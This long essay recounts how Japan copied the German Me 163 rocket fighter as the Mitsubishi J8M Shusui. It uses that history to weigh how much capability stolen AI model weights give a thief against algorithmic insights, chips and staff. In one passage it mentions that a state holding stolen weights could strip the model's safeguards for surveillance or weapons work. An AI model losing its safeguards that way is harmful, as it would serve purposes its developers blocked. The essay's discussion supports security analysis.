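# Japan's copy of the Me 163 rocket fighter and what it suggests about stolen AI model weights

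## The rocket fighter, the licence and the question about AI models

The Messerschmitt Me 163 Komet was a German interceptor of the Second World War and the only rocket-powered fighter to enter operational service. Late in 1943 Germany agreed to let its ally Japan build the aircraft and its engine under licence. Most of the drawings and hardware were lost when the submarines carrying them sank, and Japanese engineers had to reconstruct much of the design from what little arrived. Their version, the Mitsubishi J8M Shusui (Ki-200 to the army), flew once under its own power, in July 1945, and crashed. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face a related question. If someone steals the file that holds a trained AI model, how much of the company's ability does the thief gain?

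### A fighter with minutes of fuel

Work on the aircraft began in 1937 at a German institute for glider research, under the aerodynamicist Alexander Lippisch. Most aircraft use a small horizontal surface at the tail to stay balanced in flight, but Lippisch had spent years designing research aircraft that relied on the shape and sweep of the wing instead. *Messerschmitt Me 163B Komet*, by the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, describes the fighter as the end of that line of designs. In January 1939 Lippisch and his team moved to the Messerschmitt company. The finished fighter still had some features of a glider. The pilot dropped the wheels just after take-off, glided home when the fuel ran out and landed on a skid.

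The early version, the Me 163A, first flew under rocket power in 1941. Stokes (1998), in *Hydrogen Peroxide for Power and Propulsion*, puts the flight on 13 August; another common date is 1 September. On 2 October that year a prototype passed 1,000 kilometres an hour, when advanced fighters in service were trying to reach about 640. Trouble with the engine and fuels delayed the first powered flight of the armed version, the Me 163B, until the summer of 1943, and it entered service only in mid-1944.

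By then it could reach about 12,000 metres in four minutes, according to the University of Houston's *The ME-163B Komet*, and fly some 320 kilometres an hour faster than the best Allied fighters. But at full throttle the engine emptied the tanks in seven and a half minutes or less, which left a combat range of about 80 kilometres.

The engine came from Hellmuth Walter, an engineer in Kiel who wanted to drive submarines under water without outside air. He chose concentrated hydrogen peroxide, which breaks down into steam and oxygen on contact with a catalyst (2H₂O₂ → 2H₂O + O₂) and gives off a lot of heat. The Me 163A flew on that reaction alone, with up to 750 kilograms of thrust. The heavier Me 163B needed about twice as much, so its engine, the Walter HWK 509A, also burned a fuel in the hot oxygen. The Germans called the peroxide, at about 80 per cent strength, T-Stoff (*Stoff* means "substance").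 They called the fuel C-Stoff, a mixture of methanol and hydrazine hydrate with copper salts added as a catalyst. The two liquids ignited violently on contact, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force notes in *Walter HWK 509A Rocket*.

That made the engine work, but it also made the aircraft dangerous to handle. T-Stoff could set fire to cloth, wood or skin. Dickinson College's *Rocket Fuel* describes ground crews loading the liquids separately and washing down the aircraft and themselves after each one. Leaks after a hard landing could start a fire or an explosion, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force records that the fuels sometimes exploded without warning. The Germans had learned of the hazard in 1934, when an army researcher, Dr Wahmke, tried to mix peroxide and alcohol before they reached the combustion chamber and the feed tank detonated, with fatal results.

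Peroxide of that strength was also hard to make. Impurities act as catalysts, so a dirty batch can begin to break down in the tank. When Walter first wrote to a Munich chemical firm in 1933, the strongest peroxide on offer seems to have been about 35 per cent. According to Stokes, German industry had reached 70 per cent by 1936 and 80 per cent by 1940, with the navy's backing. *Hydrogen Peroxide* (1947), an article in a naval engineering journal, says that none of the German peroxide engines could have succeeded unless somebody had first worked out how to produce and handle the liquid.

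### What Japan wanted and what Germany promised

Japanese military attachés saw the Me 163 at Bad Zwischenahn, the airfield where a Luftwaffe test unit was preparing it for service. By late 1943 officials in Tokyo had watched the Allies bomb Germany and expected the Boeing B-29, a new American heavy bomber, to do the same to Japan. The B-29 flew too high for most Japanese fighters to catch, which History of War's *Mitsubishi J8M/ Ki-200 Shusui (Swinging Sword)* gives as the reason for Japan's hurry. Short endurance matters less in an interceptor than in most fighters, because the defender can wait near the factory or city the bombers are coming to attack.

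War Thunder Wiki's *Development of the Ki-200*, a community-written history on a video game's site that should be treated with caution, reports that some of the attachés thought Japan would struggle to make enough of the special fuels. Others feared that the aircraft and engine would take resources that Japan needed elsewhere, but the supporters won.

Under the terms of late 1943, Germany was to deliver the following by the spring of 1944:

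- complete drawings of the Me 163B and of the HWK 509A engine
- one complete aircraft
- two sets of sub-assemblies and components
- three complete engines

Germany also agreed to pass on later improvements and to let the Japanese study how German factories made the aircraft and the engine and how the Luftwaffe operated the fighter. Japan paid 20 million Reichsmarks. War Thunder Wiki gives this as the price of the engine licence alone, while other accounts treat it as the price of the whole agreement.

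The right to study factories and squadrons is the most telling part of the deal. Japan already had a large aircraft industry, and Mitsubishi had designed the Zero, the navy's standard fighter. Yet even with full drawings and a sample aircraft on order, the buyers wanted to watch Germans build and fly the plane.

### Know-how, complements and the ability to learn

They hoped to pick up know-how there, the practical knowledge that people need to make or run a thing beyond what is in its design documents. For example, a bakery's recipe gives a temperature and a time, but the baker also knows that the oven runs hot at the back, and so turns the trays halfway through. Nobody has written this down, although someone could.

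Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words and usually passes between people who work together. Most adults who ride a bicycle cannot explain how they keep it upright, and a child could not learn to ride just by reading an explanation. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the term in the 1950s, later summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell."

The Allies ran into this problem after 1945, when they tried to collect German technology. The historian Douglas O'Reagan has compared their efforts. American and British investigators wrote reports, which their own side found relatively ineffective, while France placed students alongside experts in German laboratories and factories, with better results, according to the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (2021). Physics Today's review of O'Reagan's book, *Technological reparations in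 the aftermath of World War II*, draws the same lesson, that technology does not transfer without the people who know how to use it. *Types of Knowledge and Their Roles in Technology Transfer* goes further and suggests that the world could in effect "uninvent" the atomic bomb if the people who hold the tacit knowledge died without passing it on.

A different sort of gap is a missing complement, which is anything a design needs to be useful but does not contain. An electric car needs somewhere to charge, and a better manual will not help a household without a socket. For the Me 163, the most important complement was a chemical industry that could make strong, pure peroxide by the ton.

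How much these gaps matter depends on the recipient's absorptive capacity, which is its existing ability to understand and use outside technology. A Spanish speaker who has never studied Portuguese can follow most of a Portuguese newspaper, while a Finnish speaker who has never studied it will understand almost nothing. Scholars of international relations have often assumed that latecomers can catch up cheaply by free riding on the leaders' research. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* tests that assumption against advanced American weapons and argues that copying and cyber espionage have limits.

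### What an AI model consists of

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable settings, called model weights. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The formula is *p* = *f*(*x*; *w*), where *p* is the set of probabilities, *x* is the text so far, *f* is the pattern of calculations, or architecture, and *w* is the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, defined model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as all the parameters that a model learns in training.

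Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. A program feeds the model a passage of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that follow, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. It repeats this over a vast body of text, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Further rounds of training then turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

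Inference means running the trained model to get answers, without changing its weights. The model takes the user's text and produces probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A frontier model (one at or near the most advanced level of its day) is usually too large for a single chip. Developers therefore depend on serving software, which loads the weights onto many chips and runs the model correctly and fast for many requests at once.

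Developers also hold algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge they use to build and improve models. In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that these are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers. An insight may be small enough to leak in a chat at a party, while stealing weights means copying a file.

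Some models can be obtained without theft because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Someone who downloads one of these open-weight models has much the same kind of file as a thief would, so these models are a useful test of what the file is worth alone. A rival can also imitate a model without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

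### Does the file carry the ability?

The question is whether having the weights gives a less capable actor what the developer has. The best-known answer, which is close to yes, comes from Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study. Nevo gave it in an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), citing estimates of 78 million dollars to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief might still need details of the architecture and some skill in machine learning, but Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights.

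That comparison is fair but leaves out the cost of getting the chips, the serving software and the staff. Half a cent is what one more answer costs somebody who already has them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how ready the US government is for AI-related threats, quotes a more careful statement from the RAND team that weights could let a malicious actor use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost in some cases, "though not all".

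Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw a sharper distinction between stolen weights and stolen insights. They argue that a weights file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research, while the value of an insight depends on the recipient's computing power, data and engineers. (Nevo is one of the report's authors, so this is not an independent second opinion.) But they also count techniques for running models faster and more cheaply as insights. A thief who took only the weights would have to find those techniques elsewhere, which suggests that the value of weights also depends on the recipient, though how much is disputed.

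It also matters which of the developer's abilities the thief wants. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that Banerjee says was written in haste, argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model because it lacks the chips and scale to compete on price. It would also learn little from the weights about how to build the next model. The same state could still remove the model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons work. An online forum question, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, raises a possibility closer to the Japanese case, that thieves might end up with an "inferior bizarro model" that resembles the original but performs worse.

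Nobody seems to have compared the Shusui with a stolen AI model in print. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come closest when they discuss what a recipient must already have, but they do not discuss the aircraft. The comparison is weak because engineers working from a drawing may build a wing badly, while a copied weights file is identical to the original. Mitsubishi had to build the aircraft again, but someone who steals a model already has its most expensive part finished. The thief still needs chips to run it on, software, and people who can work with both. These are more like the Me 163's peroxide plants and ground crews than its airframe.

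## What reached Japan and how the airframe was copied

By the time Germany had parts and drawings of the Me 163 ready to ship, only submarines could carry them. Cargo ships had run the Allied blockade since 1941, but so many sank that Germany stopped using them in January 1944. Submarines carried much less and took two to three months at best. *Blockade-Running Between Europe and the Far East by Submarines, 1942-44*, an American intelligence report dated 1 December 1944, lists 16 submarine voyages from Europe to the Far East in 1943, with 3 losses, and 18 voyages in 1944 up to 11 November, with 10 losses.

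The Allies often knew that the submarines were coming. *H-033-1* (Cox, 2019), a history of the voyages by the director of the US Navy's history office, explains that American and British codebreakers were reading the German and Japanese messages that arranged the trips.

Germany had promised to deliver everything by the spring of 1944. The first submarine known to have carried Me 163 material left on 30 March, so it would probably have arrived late even if the voyage had gone perfectly.

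### Three submarines

RO-501 was the German submarine U-1224 until Germany handed it over to the Japanese navy in February 1944. A Japanese crew had travelled to Europe on another submarine to train on RO-501 and sail it home. It left Kiel on 30 March with metals, optical glass and, by Cox's account, a full set of Me 163 blueprints. The airframe was probably aboard too, although Cox does not list it. On 13 May an American group built around the escort carrier USS Bogue found the submarine in the mid-Atlantic, west of the Cape Verde Islands. One of the carrier's escorts picked it up on sonar at about 750 metres and sank it, killing everyone aboard.

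I-29 left Lorient, in occupied France, on 16 April. It carried a Walter HWK 509A-1 (the Me 163's engine), a jet engine and 18 passengers. On 14 July it reached Japanese-held Singapore, where the passengers got off. Cox writes that they took blueprints and drawings but that most of the cargo stayed aboard for the last leg to Japan. Six days later I-29 radioed its detailed schedule for that leg. Codebreakers in Hawaii decoded the message, and three American submarines went to intercept I-29 in the Luzon Strait, north of the Philippines. On 26 July one of them, USS Sawfish, hit I-29 with three torpedoes, and it sank with the rocket engine aboard.

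U-864 left Kiel in December 1944, ran aground and put in at Bergen for repairs. In February 1945 the British submarine HMS Venturer sank it off Norway, killing all 73 people aboard. Some accounts say it carried a second Me 163. Cox lists jet engine parts, guidance systems for V-2 missiles and 65 tons of mercury, but no Me 163. A second airframe would have come too late to help much with copying the shape, because Japanese pilots had by then flown two unpowered versions of their own, but an engine would still have been useful.

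| Submarine | Left Europe | Me 163 material aboard | Fate | What reached Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RO-501 | Kiel, 30 March 1944 | Full blueprints; probably the airframe | Sank 13 May 1944 | Nothing |
| I-29 | Lorient, 16 April 1944 | One engine; a manual and some papers | Reached Singapore 14 July; sank 26 July 1944 | The manual and some papers, by air |
| U-864 | Kiel, 5 December 1944 | Possibly a second Me 163 | Sank February 1945 | Nothing |

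The agreement also covered two more engines and two sets of sub-assemblies. They do not appear in these accounts of the voyages, and some may never have left Europe. The American report lists the combustion chamber and other propulsion parts of the Me 163 among goods that were probably still in Europe awaiting shipment.

### What Iwaya carried

Commander Eiichi Iwaya (Iwatani in some accounts), a member of the Japanese naval mission in Europe, brought the surviving papers. He left I-29 at Singapore and flew on to Japan with a basic instruction manual for the Me 163 and some other documents, including a drawing of a jet engine.

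Other people with useful knowledge landed there too. The copy of the American report in NHHC's *The Navy Department Library*, the US Navy history office's online collection, lists 18 passengers who left Europe on 16 April, the day I-29 sailed. Two were experts on aircraft and one on internal combustion engines. Iwaya's name is missing, but the spellings are unreliable and he may be listed under another name. It is unclear whether any of the others worked on the Shusui.

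Japanese engineers almost certainly did not have the full German schematics, although it is common to read that they did. The full set was on RO-501, which sank. The confusion may come from statements like Cox's that "the blueprints did make it to Japan", which must refer to whatever the passengers carried off I-29. Those passengers did not take everything, because according to *Blockade-Running Between Europe and the Far East by Submarines, 1942-44*, blueprints for German radio sets were still aboard when I-29 sank.

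Accounts also disagree about whether an engine arrived. History of War says Japan received one rocket engine along with the manual, but does not name the ship that brought it. Cox places only one engine on a submarine, I-29, and describes its loss as a setback for the Japanese programme. According to the American report, no Me 163 engine parts were known to have left Europe. This is weaker evidence that no engine arrived, because the report also seems to miss the one on I-29, unless that was one of two items recorded as "propulsion equipment of rocket launching device". It could therefore have missed another engine. Someone may also have unloaded an engine at Singapore, since Cox says only that most of the cargo stayed aboard. But the claim that Japan received an engine is hard to accept without a named ship or a witness.

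According to several accounts, only documents reached Japan. Warbirds Resource Group's *Mitsubishi J7M1 Shusui* says Mitsubishi had just a simple instruction manual. Dave's Warbirds' *Mitsubishi J8M1 Shusui (no codename)* says the plans and a sample engine sank with one submarine and incomplete data arrived on a second. Both are careless hobby sites. The first gets the aircraft's designation wrong in its title, and the second calls the B-29 the B-19. Still, the second site's account is close to what the naval records suggest.

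Japanese accounts stress how little data reached Japan. *Mitsubishi Shusui and Shusui-kai*, a thread on an aviation forum, includes a summary of the navy's reaction. Staff at the navy's air arsenal at Yokosuka, its centre for aircraft research, thought Iwaya's data too thin for Japan to build the aircraft. Wada, the head of the arsenal, overruled them. Mitsubishi did not want the job for the same reason, so Wada told Koshino, a member of the arsenal's science section, to make up the missing data. The company accepted only after that, and reluctantly.

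*秋水と二号研究* (roughly, "The Shusui and the Ni-Go research"), a 2024 essay by 荒井 (Arai) on a Tokyo University of Science website, gives the bleakest account. According to the essay, Germany passed on only a few rough, sketch-like drawings. Mitsubishi's engineers studied them and immediately reported that the job was impossible, but the army and navy leadership ordered them to go ahead. This is a secondhand account written eighty years later, and the passage is mainly about the rocket engine, so the airframe designers may have had more.

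Some enthusiasts suspect that Mitsubishi had proper drawings and exaggerated the difficulty of its work after the war. They point out that the frames inside the Shusui's fuselage look almost the same as the German ones, and that the engine's pipes follow the same routes. They argue that nobody could have drawn these from imagination or from a conversation with Iwaya.

Imagination would not have been enough to produce the likeness, but a good manual could explain much of it. A manual for pilots and mechanics has to show where the tanks, pipes and controls are so that people can fill, check and repair them. It does not have to include the details a factory would need to build the aircraft, such as the thickness of a beam, the grade of steel in a fitting, or how far a part may differ from its stated size. Iwaya had also reportedly seen the real aircraft in Germany and could answer some questions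 in person.

Iwaya most likely brought a manual with enough diagrams to establish the general layout, plus some loose papers, but nothing that a factory could build from directly. That would fit both the close resemblance and the need for Koshino's work. The doubts at the arsenal also lend this some support because, if the forum summary is right, people voiced them in 1944, before anybody had a success to embellish.

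### Copying the shape

The Japanese army and navy had agreed in August 1943 to develop advanced aircraft together. For the Me 163 copy, the navy took charge of the airframe and the army the engine. The army wanted a new design because it judged that starting afresh would take about as much work as copying, but the navy wanted a faithful copy because the German shape had already flown and proved stable.

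The Me 163 had no horizontal tail, so the wing alone had to bring the nose back when it pitched too far up or down. A small mistake in the wing's sweep or the aircraft's balance could make it dangerous to fly. Japanese engineers designing a new airframe would have had to repeat some of Lippisch's trial and error.

The navy got its way, and in July 1944, the month I-29 reached Singapore, it issued a specification for a rocket-powered interceptor. The specification was known as 19-shi because 1944 was the nineteenth year of Emperor Hirohito's reign. Mitsubishi won the contract, and Mijiro Takahashi led the design. The army's research institute secretly worked on a longer-range version, the Ki-202, but had not started building it when Japan surrendered.

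According to History of War, Takahashi's team planned to copy the Me 163's outer shape and use the same type of rocket, but design a new interior layout. This suited what they had, because the outside of an aircraft can be described by a limited set of measurements, while the inside depends on thousands of decisions about parts. Mitsubishi would have had to change many of those parts anyway to fit its own factories and suppliers. The team had a full-size mock-up ready in September 1944, and the two services approved it three weeks later.

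The result looked very much like the German aircraft from outside. The main differences were:

- a plywood main spar (the beam that carries most of the load on the wing) and a wooden tail fin
- no armoured glass in the cockpit
- less ammunition and slightly less fuel
- two Japanese 30 mm cannon, which fired their shells faster than the German guns

Fully loaded, the Shusui weighed roughly 3,900 kilograms, about 400 less than the Me 163B. Some of that saving came from giving the pilot less protection and some from reducing how long he could fly and shoot, so the lower weight is a poor measure of whether the Japanese had improved the design.

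While Mitsubishi worked on the fighter, the arsenal at Yokosuka built an all-wood glider of the same shape, the MXY8 Akigusa ("autumn grass"). Lieutenant-Commander Toyohiko Inuzuka flew it on 8 December 1944 at Hyakurigahara airfield. By the usual account, he found that it handled almost exactly like the Me 163. No Me 163 had reached Japan, so he was presumably comparing it with German descriptions. But the flight did show that the copied shape was controllable, the main thing the designers needed to know.

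The arsenal built two more of these gliders and sent one to the army to try. Other companies then made a heavier version with water tanks, which gave it the weight of a fighter carrying its engine and weapons. Between them they built fifty or sixty gliders, and both services began to train pilots on them. This training was more useful than it would have been for most fighters because the Shusui would have to glide home anyway, so a pilot could practise the whole descent and landing without fuel.

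On 8 January 1945, only about six months after the specification, another aircraft towed a Shusui prototype into the air with water ballast in place of its engine and fuel tanks. The test confirmed that Mitsubishi's own airframe behaved as the designers expected.

### Why the airframe went well

Mitsubishi already knew how to build aircraft. Planes of Fame Air Museum's *Mitsubishi J8M1 'Shusui'* points out that it made the "Betty" bomber as well as the Zero. Its engineers could work out how thick a spar had to be, and its workers knew how to make one. They needed the German papers for a tailless shape that worked, and could supply most of the rest themselves. A country without an aircraft industry would have got much less from the same manual.

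The arsenal helped in the same way. Koshino could make up for missing data only because Japan had people who understood aerodynamics and structures well enough to see what was missing. This is absorptive capacity, and it explains why the doubters at the arsenal and Mitsubishi could be right about the papers and still be too pessimistic about the airframe.

Wooden gliders also let the designers look for mistakes in the shape early and cheaply, since a glider needs no engine, no special fuel and little scarce metal. If it had pitched badly, they could have changed the wing before Mitsubishi committed to dozens of fighters. But the gliders could not show how the aircraft would behave near its top speed, or with a rocket running and liquid sloshing in half-empty tanks.

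The programme still did not run smoothly. The planners wanted large-scale production in about a third of the usual time for a Japanese aircraft project, and suppliers struggled to keep up. American bombers hit Nagoya, where Mitsubishi had its plant, and moving production out of the big cities caused more delay. The navy kept asking for changes. Morale in the design team was reportedly poor, and some engineers thought they should be copying Germany's jet fighter, the Messerschmitt Me 262, instead. Mitsubishi had built only seven Shusuis when Japan surrendered, although it and its partners had much of the tooling ready to make more.

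### Twelve months against six years

The Shusui first flew under rocket power on 7 July 1945, a year after the specification. The Germans began in 1937 and took about four years to reach that point with the Me 163A and about six with the Me 163B, the version Japan was copying. A manual and a few papers appear to have saved Japan about five years.

That comparison overstates how much time copying saved. The German programme had to develop an engine and its fuels as well as an airframe, and trouble with the engine and fuels delayed the Me 163B. Japan set out to copy an engine that already worked. Some of the speed also came from Japan's urgent schedule, which would have sped up a purely Japanese design too. And a first flight is an early milestone. Germany had an aircraft in service by mid-1944, but Japan never put its copy into service.

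Comparing only the airframes is fairer, and the gain still looks large. Mitsubishi and the arsenal went from a specification to a flying glider in about five months and to a towed prototype in six, while Lippisch's research aircraft had taken years. A Japanese team starting from nothing probably would not have settled on a safe tailless shape by the first winter, though a more conventional rocket fighter might have been quicker to design.

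If the army was right that a new design would have taken about as much work as a copy, the German papers saved Mitsubishi the search for a workable design more than they saved it drawing or calculation. The designers knew before they started that an aircraft of this shape could take off, climb steeply and land, and they knew its rough proportions. That information fits on a few pages, so losing most of the shipment did less harm to the airframe work than one might expect.

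For AI, this is closer to stealing an algorithmic insight than to stealing model weights, which arrive complete. A developer that learns which of several training methods worked for a rival can skip the others. Its engineers may still have to write all their own code and work out what is missing from the leaked note, much as Koshino and Takahashi's team had to fill gaps in the information they received.

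Japan could also test the airframe with less outside help than any other part of the Me 163. From January 1945, Mitsubishi had a prototype that could fly behind a tow plane, but the first one with a rocket engine was not ready until June.

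## The engine, the propellants and the first flight

The engine took longer than the airframe because Japan had plenty of experience with aircraft but little with liquid-fuelled rockets. The engine would also have been useless without a supply of two dangerous liquid propellants.

### How the Walter engine worked

At full thrust the Walter HWK 509A burned several kilograms of liquid every second. The liquids had to enter a chamber already full of hot gas at high pressure, so something had to force them in. Some of Walter's early rockets used compressed air. In a fighter carrying two tonnes of propellant that would have meant thick, heavy tanks, so Walter used pumps and ran them on some of the peroxide:

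1. An electric motor started the pumps and sent a little peroxide into a steam generator, a small vessel with a catalyst inside.
2. The peroxide broke down into hot steam and oxygen, which spun a turbine.
3. The turbine took over from the electric motor and drove two pumps, one for the peroxide (T-Stoff) and one for the fuel (C-Stoff).
4. The pumps pushed both liquids through a control unit, which kept them in proportion, and into the combustion chamber. They ignited as soon as they met, so the engine needed no spark.
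5. The hot gas rushed out of a nozzle at the tail and drove the aircraft forward. Some of the pumped peroxide went back to the steam generator and kept the turbine spinning.

Once started, the engine powered its own propellant pumps. This saved weight, but air in the peroxide line could cut off both the turbine's steam and the oxygen for the flame. Too much of one liquid could also collect in the chamber and explode when the other arrived. A safety device that stopped the engine when the flow faltered made sense on the ground but could be dangerous just after take-off.

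Walter's team reached this design in steps. According to Stokes, the rocket they built for a light biplane in autumn 1936 gave 150 kilograms of thrust for 45 seconds, and the next gave 300 kilograms for 30 seconds. In November 1937 a Heinkel He 112 fighter flew with a Walter engine that gave 1,000 kilograms of thrust. It was the first of these engines with a steam-driven pump and the first whose thrust the pilot could control, but it too lasted only 30 seconds at full power. The Me 163B did not fly under power until 1943, seven years after Walter built the biplane's rocket.

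Walter also had a rival. Wernher von Braun, who later led the development of the V-2 missile, was working on an engine that used liquid oxygen, and the He 112 flew with both. Von Braun's engine caused several fires and destroyed an aircraft, which counted in Walter's favour. (荒井 credits von Braun with the technology in the Shusui's engine, but this is a mistake.)

By 1943, Walter's engineers had spent years learning which designs leaked, stalled or blew up. Stokes notes that they continued to have trouble with catalysts. A manual that tells a pilot how to start the engine, or a mechanic how to drain it, doesn't need to describe the designs that failed.

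### The Toku-Ro.2

The two services had agreed that the army would handle the engine, but the navy's air arsenal in Yokosuka did much of the work with Mitsubishi. They called their version the Toku-Ro.2, roughly "special rocket number 2", or KR10. They had to adapt the German design for Japanese factories, materials and tools, probably without a German engine to measure.

Japan already had some experience with rockets. 荒井 points to the Ohka, a piloted suicide aircraft with solid-fuel rockets. But a solid rocket is just a tube of propellant that burns until it is gone, with no pumps, valves or turbine, so building one teaches an engineer little about the hardest parts of the Walter engine. The Japanese army had also worked on guided missiles with small peroxide rockets, which were closer to what the Shusui needed but had only a fraction of the thrust.

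According to 荒井, the engineers who had called the job impossible then worked day and night and finished it in about a year. That is quick for an engine of this type, even allowing for its later problems.

The Japanese engine was somewhat weaker than the German one. Warbirds Resource Group gives its thrust as 3,300 pounds, or about 1,500 kilograms, while the usual figures for the HWK 509A are between 1,600 and 1,700 kilograms, depending on the version. The Shusui was also lighter. At full load its thrust was about 38 per cent of its weight, compared with about 40 per cent for a Me 163B with the stronger engine. These numbers fit Mitsubishi's calculation that the saving in weight did not quite make up for the loss of thrust.

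The other performance figures are less trustworthy. Warbirds Resource Group lists a top speed of 800 kilometres an hour, a climb to 12,000 metres in 3 minutes 50 seconds and a powered endurance of 5 minutes 30 seconds. The only powered flight ended at about 400 metres, so these must all be estimates. The climb is plausible, because it is a little slower than the three to three and a half minutes usually quoted for the Me 163 (some sources say four), and the Japanese aircraft had slightly less thrust for its weight. The top speed is harder to believe, because it is about 150 kilometres an hour below the German fighter's. If drag rises with the square of speed, 12 per cent less thrust should reduce the speed of an aircraft of the same shape by only about 6 per cent, or some 60 kilometres an hour.

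The Me 163's fuel lasted up to seven and a half minutes, and the Shusui carried only slightly less propellant. If the endurance figures for the two aircraft were comparable, the Japanese engine would have been much worse at turning propellant into thrust. They may not be comparable, because a pilot can make the fuel last much longer by throttling back.

Reliability mattered more to the Shusui than a small loss of thrust, which would not have ruined it. The engine builders were well behind the airframe designers on reliability. The airframe designers could test their work with a wooden glider, but the engine builders had no cheap equivalent. To test a pump, valve or combustion chamber, they had to run it with the real propellants, and a failure could destroy the part and the test stand and kill people nearby. It is unclear how long the Toku-Ro.2 had run at full thrust on the ground before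 it flew.

### Could Japan make the propellants?

Japan is often said to have lacked the fuel for the Shusui. Some of the attachés who saw the Me 163 in Germany had reportedly expected this. The claim could mean that Japan did not know how to make the propellants, or that it could not make enough of them.

Warbirds Resource Group gives the Shusui's weight as 3,186 pounds empty and 8,598 pounds loaded, a difference of about 2,450 kilograms. Subtracting the pilot, ammunition and other equipment leaves roughly two tonnes of propellant, most of it peroxide. Twelve fighters flying once a day would have used over 700 tonnes of propellant a month, and training, engine tests and spoiled batches would have added to that.

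The best evidence about know-how comes from the Americans who went through Japan's laboratories after the surrender. The US Navy set up a technical mission for this on 14 August 1945. It eventually employed 655 officers and men and published 185 reports, according to the U.S. Naval History Division's *Reports of the U.S. Naval Technical Mission to Japan* (1974). One report, from February 1946, covers rocket fuels of the peroxide and hydrazine type. Most of its 114 pages are Japanese research papers from the First Naval Fuel Depot at Ofuna, south of Tokyo.

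Those papers, listed in the U.S. Naval Technical Mission to Japan's *T.O.M. Microfilm Reel 231*, cover nearly every stage of making and using the propellant. Several are about ways of making peroxide, and others are about stabilising it and choosing metals for the equipment to make, store and carry it. Two deal with hydrazine, an ingredient of the second liquid, and one with burning it together with peroxide. Another describes the design and operation of peroxide concentration plants at the depot.

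The people asking these questions had some idea how to begin. The navy's chemists were studying which metals are safe to use with strong peroxide and how to keep it stable for weeks, which anyone who has to store and move it needs to know. Someone who has only read about it may know just that it can break down in a dirty tank. The word "operation" also suggests that the concentration plants existed and ran, but the title doesn't show how well, and a plant at a research depot may have been small.

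The chemical plants also needed ceramic equipment, because strong peroxide attacks or reacts with many ordinary materials and good corrosion-resistant metal was scarce. In the doctoral thesis *Ceramics Production and Distribution during the Wartime Regime* (2017), 萩谷 (Hagiya) records that pottery makers received orders for ware used in making rocket-plane propellant. They knew it as the "Ro-go weapon". These orders, like those for ceramic hand grenades and landmine casings, were in addition to the government's normal production plan for the industry.

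Japan had plenty of tacit knowledge for this part of the job. Hagiya reproduces notes by two army men who visited the pottery town of Shigaraki in April 1944 to see how it made the landmine casings. They wrote that firing was the hardest part. Workers threw pine logs into the kiln by hand and judged the temperature by eye. The town could also make acid-proof vessels holding 3,000 litres. It is unclear whether Shigaraki made any of the ceramics for the rocket programme, but with kilns like these Japan did not need German instructions to make large ceramic tanks.

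The kilns needed fuel and workers, and both were in short supply. The government had forced small potteries to merge or close, and the number of ceramics businesses fell from about 8,500 in January 1942 to 2,300 in March 1944. By the last months of the war, potteries were struggling to get fuel, and air raids made things worse.

The chemists had other urgent work. Imported oil was running out, and the same depot was studying how to make aviation petrol from soya beans and pine roots, and fuel from rubber. The U.S. Naval Technical Mission to Japan devoted 204 pages to the pine-root programme alone. The navy was digging up tree stumps for fuel to keep its ordinary aircraft flying, so it had little spare capacity for a new fighter that burned two tonnes of special propellants in a few minutes.

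Japan made enough propellant to test engines and fly an aircraft, and its chemists understood many of the practical problems, so it is too strong to say that Japan lacked the propellant. It probably could not have made enough for hundreds of fighters in 1945. Reliable totals for the peroxide Japan planned and produced are hard to find, so any precise figure for the shortfall would be unreliable. More German documents would have helped only a little, because Japan mostly needed plants, materials and electricity. For someone who steals model weights, the nearest counterpart to these is the computing hardware to run them.

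### The flight of 7 July 1945

After some glides with the engine installed, the navy prepared the first complete Shusui for a powered flight at Yokosuka on 7 July. The pilot was Toyohiko Inuzuka, who had flown the first Akigusa glider seven months earlier.

The ground crew filled the tanks only about halfway, a reasonable choice for a short first flight because it made the aircraft lighter and left less to burn in a crash. The Shusui took off quickly. Inuzuka dropped the wheels as planned and climbed at about 45 degrees until the engine stopped at roughly 400 metres.

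The aircraft stalled. Inuzuka recovered and turned back towards the airfield, but he had very little height. On the way in, the Shusui clipped a small building at the edge of the field and caught fire. Inuzuka died the next day.

The usual explanation is that the liquid moved away from the outlet of a half-empty tank. In a car that accelerates hard, a half-full cup of coffee spills backwards, and the Shusui was accelerating much harder than a car usually does while also pointing at the sky. With half its propellant it weighed around 2,900 kilograms, and its engine pushed with about 1,500. In a straight 45-degree climb the wings provide lift equal to only about 70 per cent of the weight. If θ is the angle between the liquid's surface and the floor of the tank, then, ignoring drag:

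tan θ ≈ 1,500 / (0.7 × 2,900) ≈ 0.74

This gives an angle of about 36 degrees, or a little less once drag is included. That much tilt might not matter in a full tank, but in a half-full one it could easily uncover an outlet near the front, so that the pump sucked in air. The safety device would then have stopped the engine, as its designers intended.

Some accounts instead blame a fault in the fuel injection system. The two explanations may overlap, because people use "fuel system" loosely for everything between the tank and the chamber. The investigating technicians asked for changes to the fuel pumps, and the navy banned further flights until the changes were made. Mitsubishi planned to fit modified engines to the sixth and seventh prototypes.

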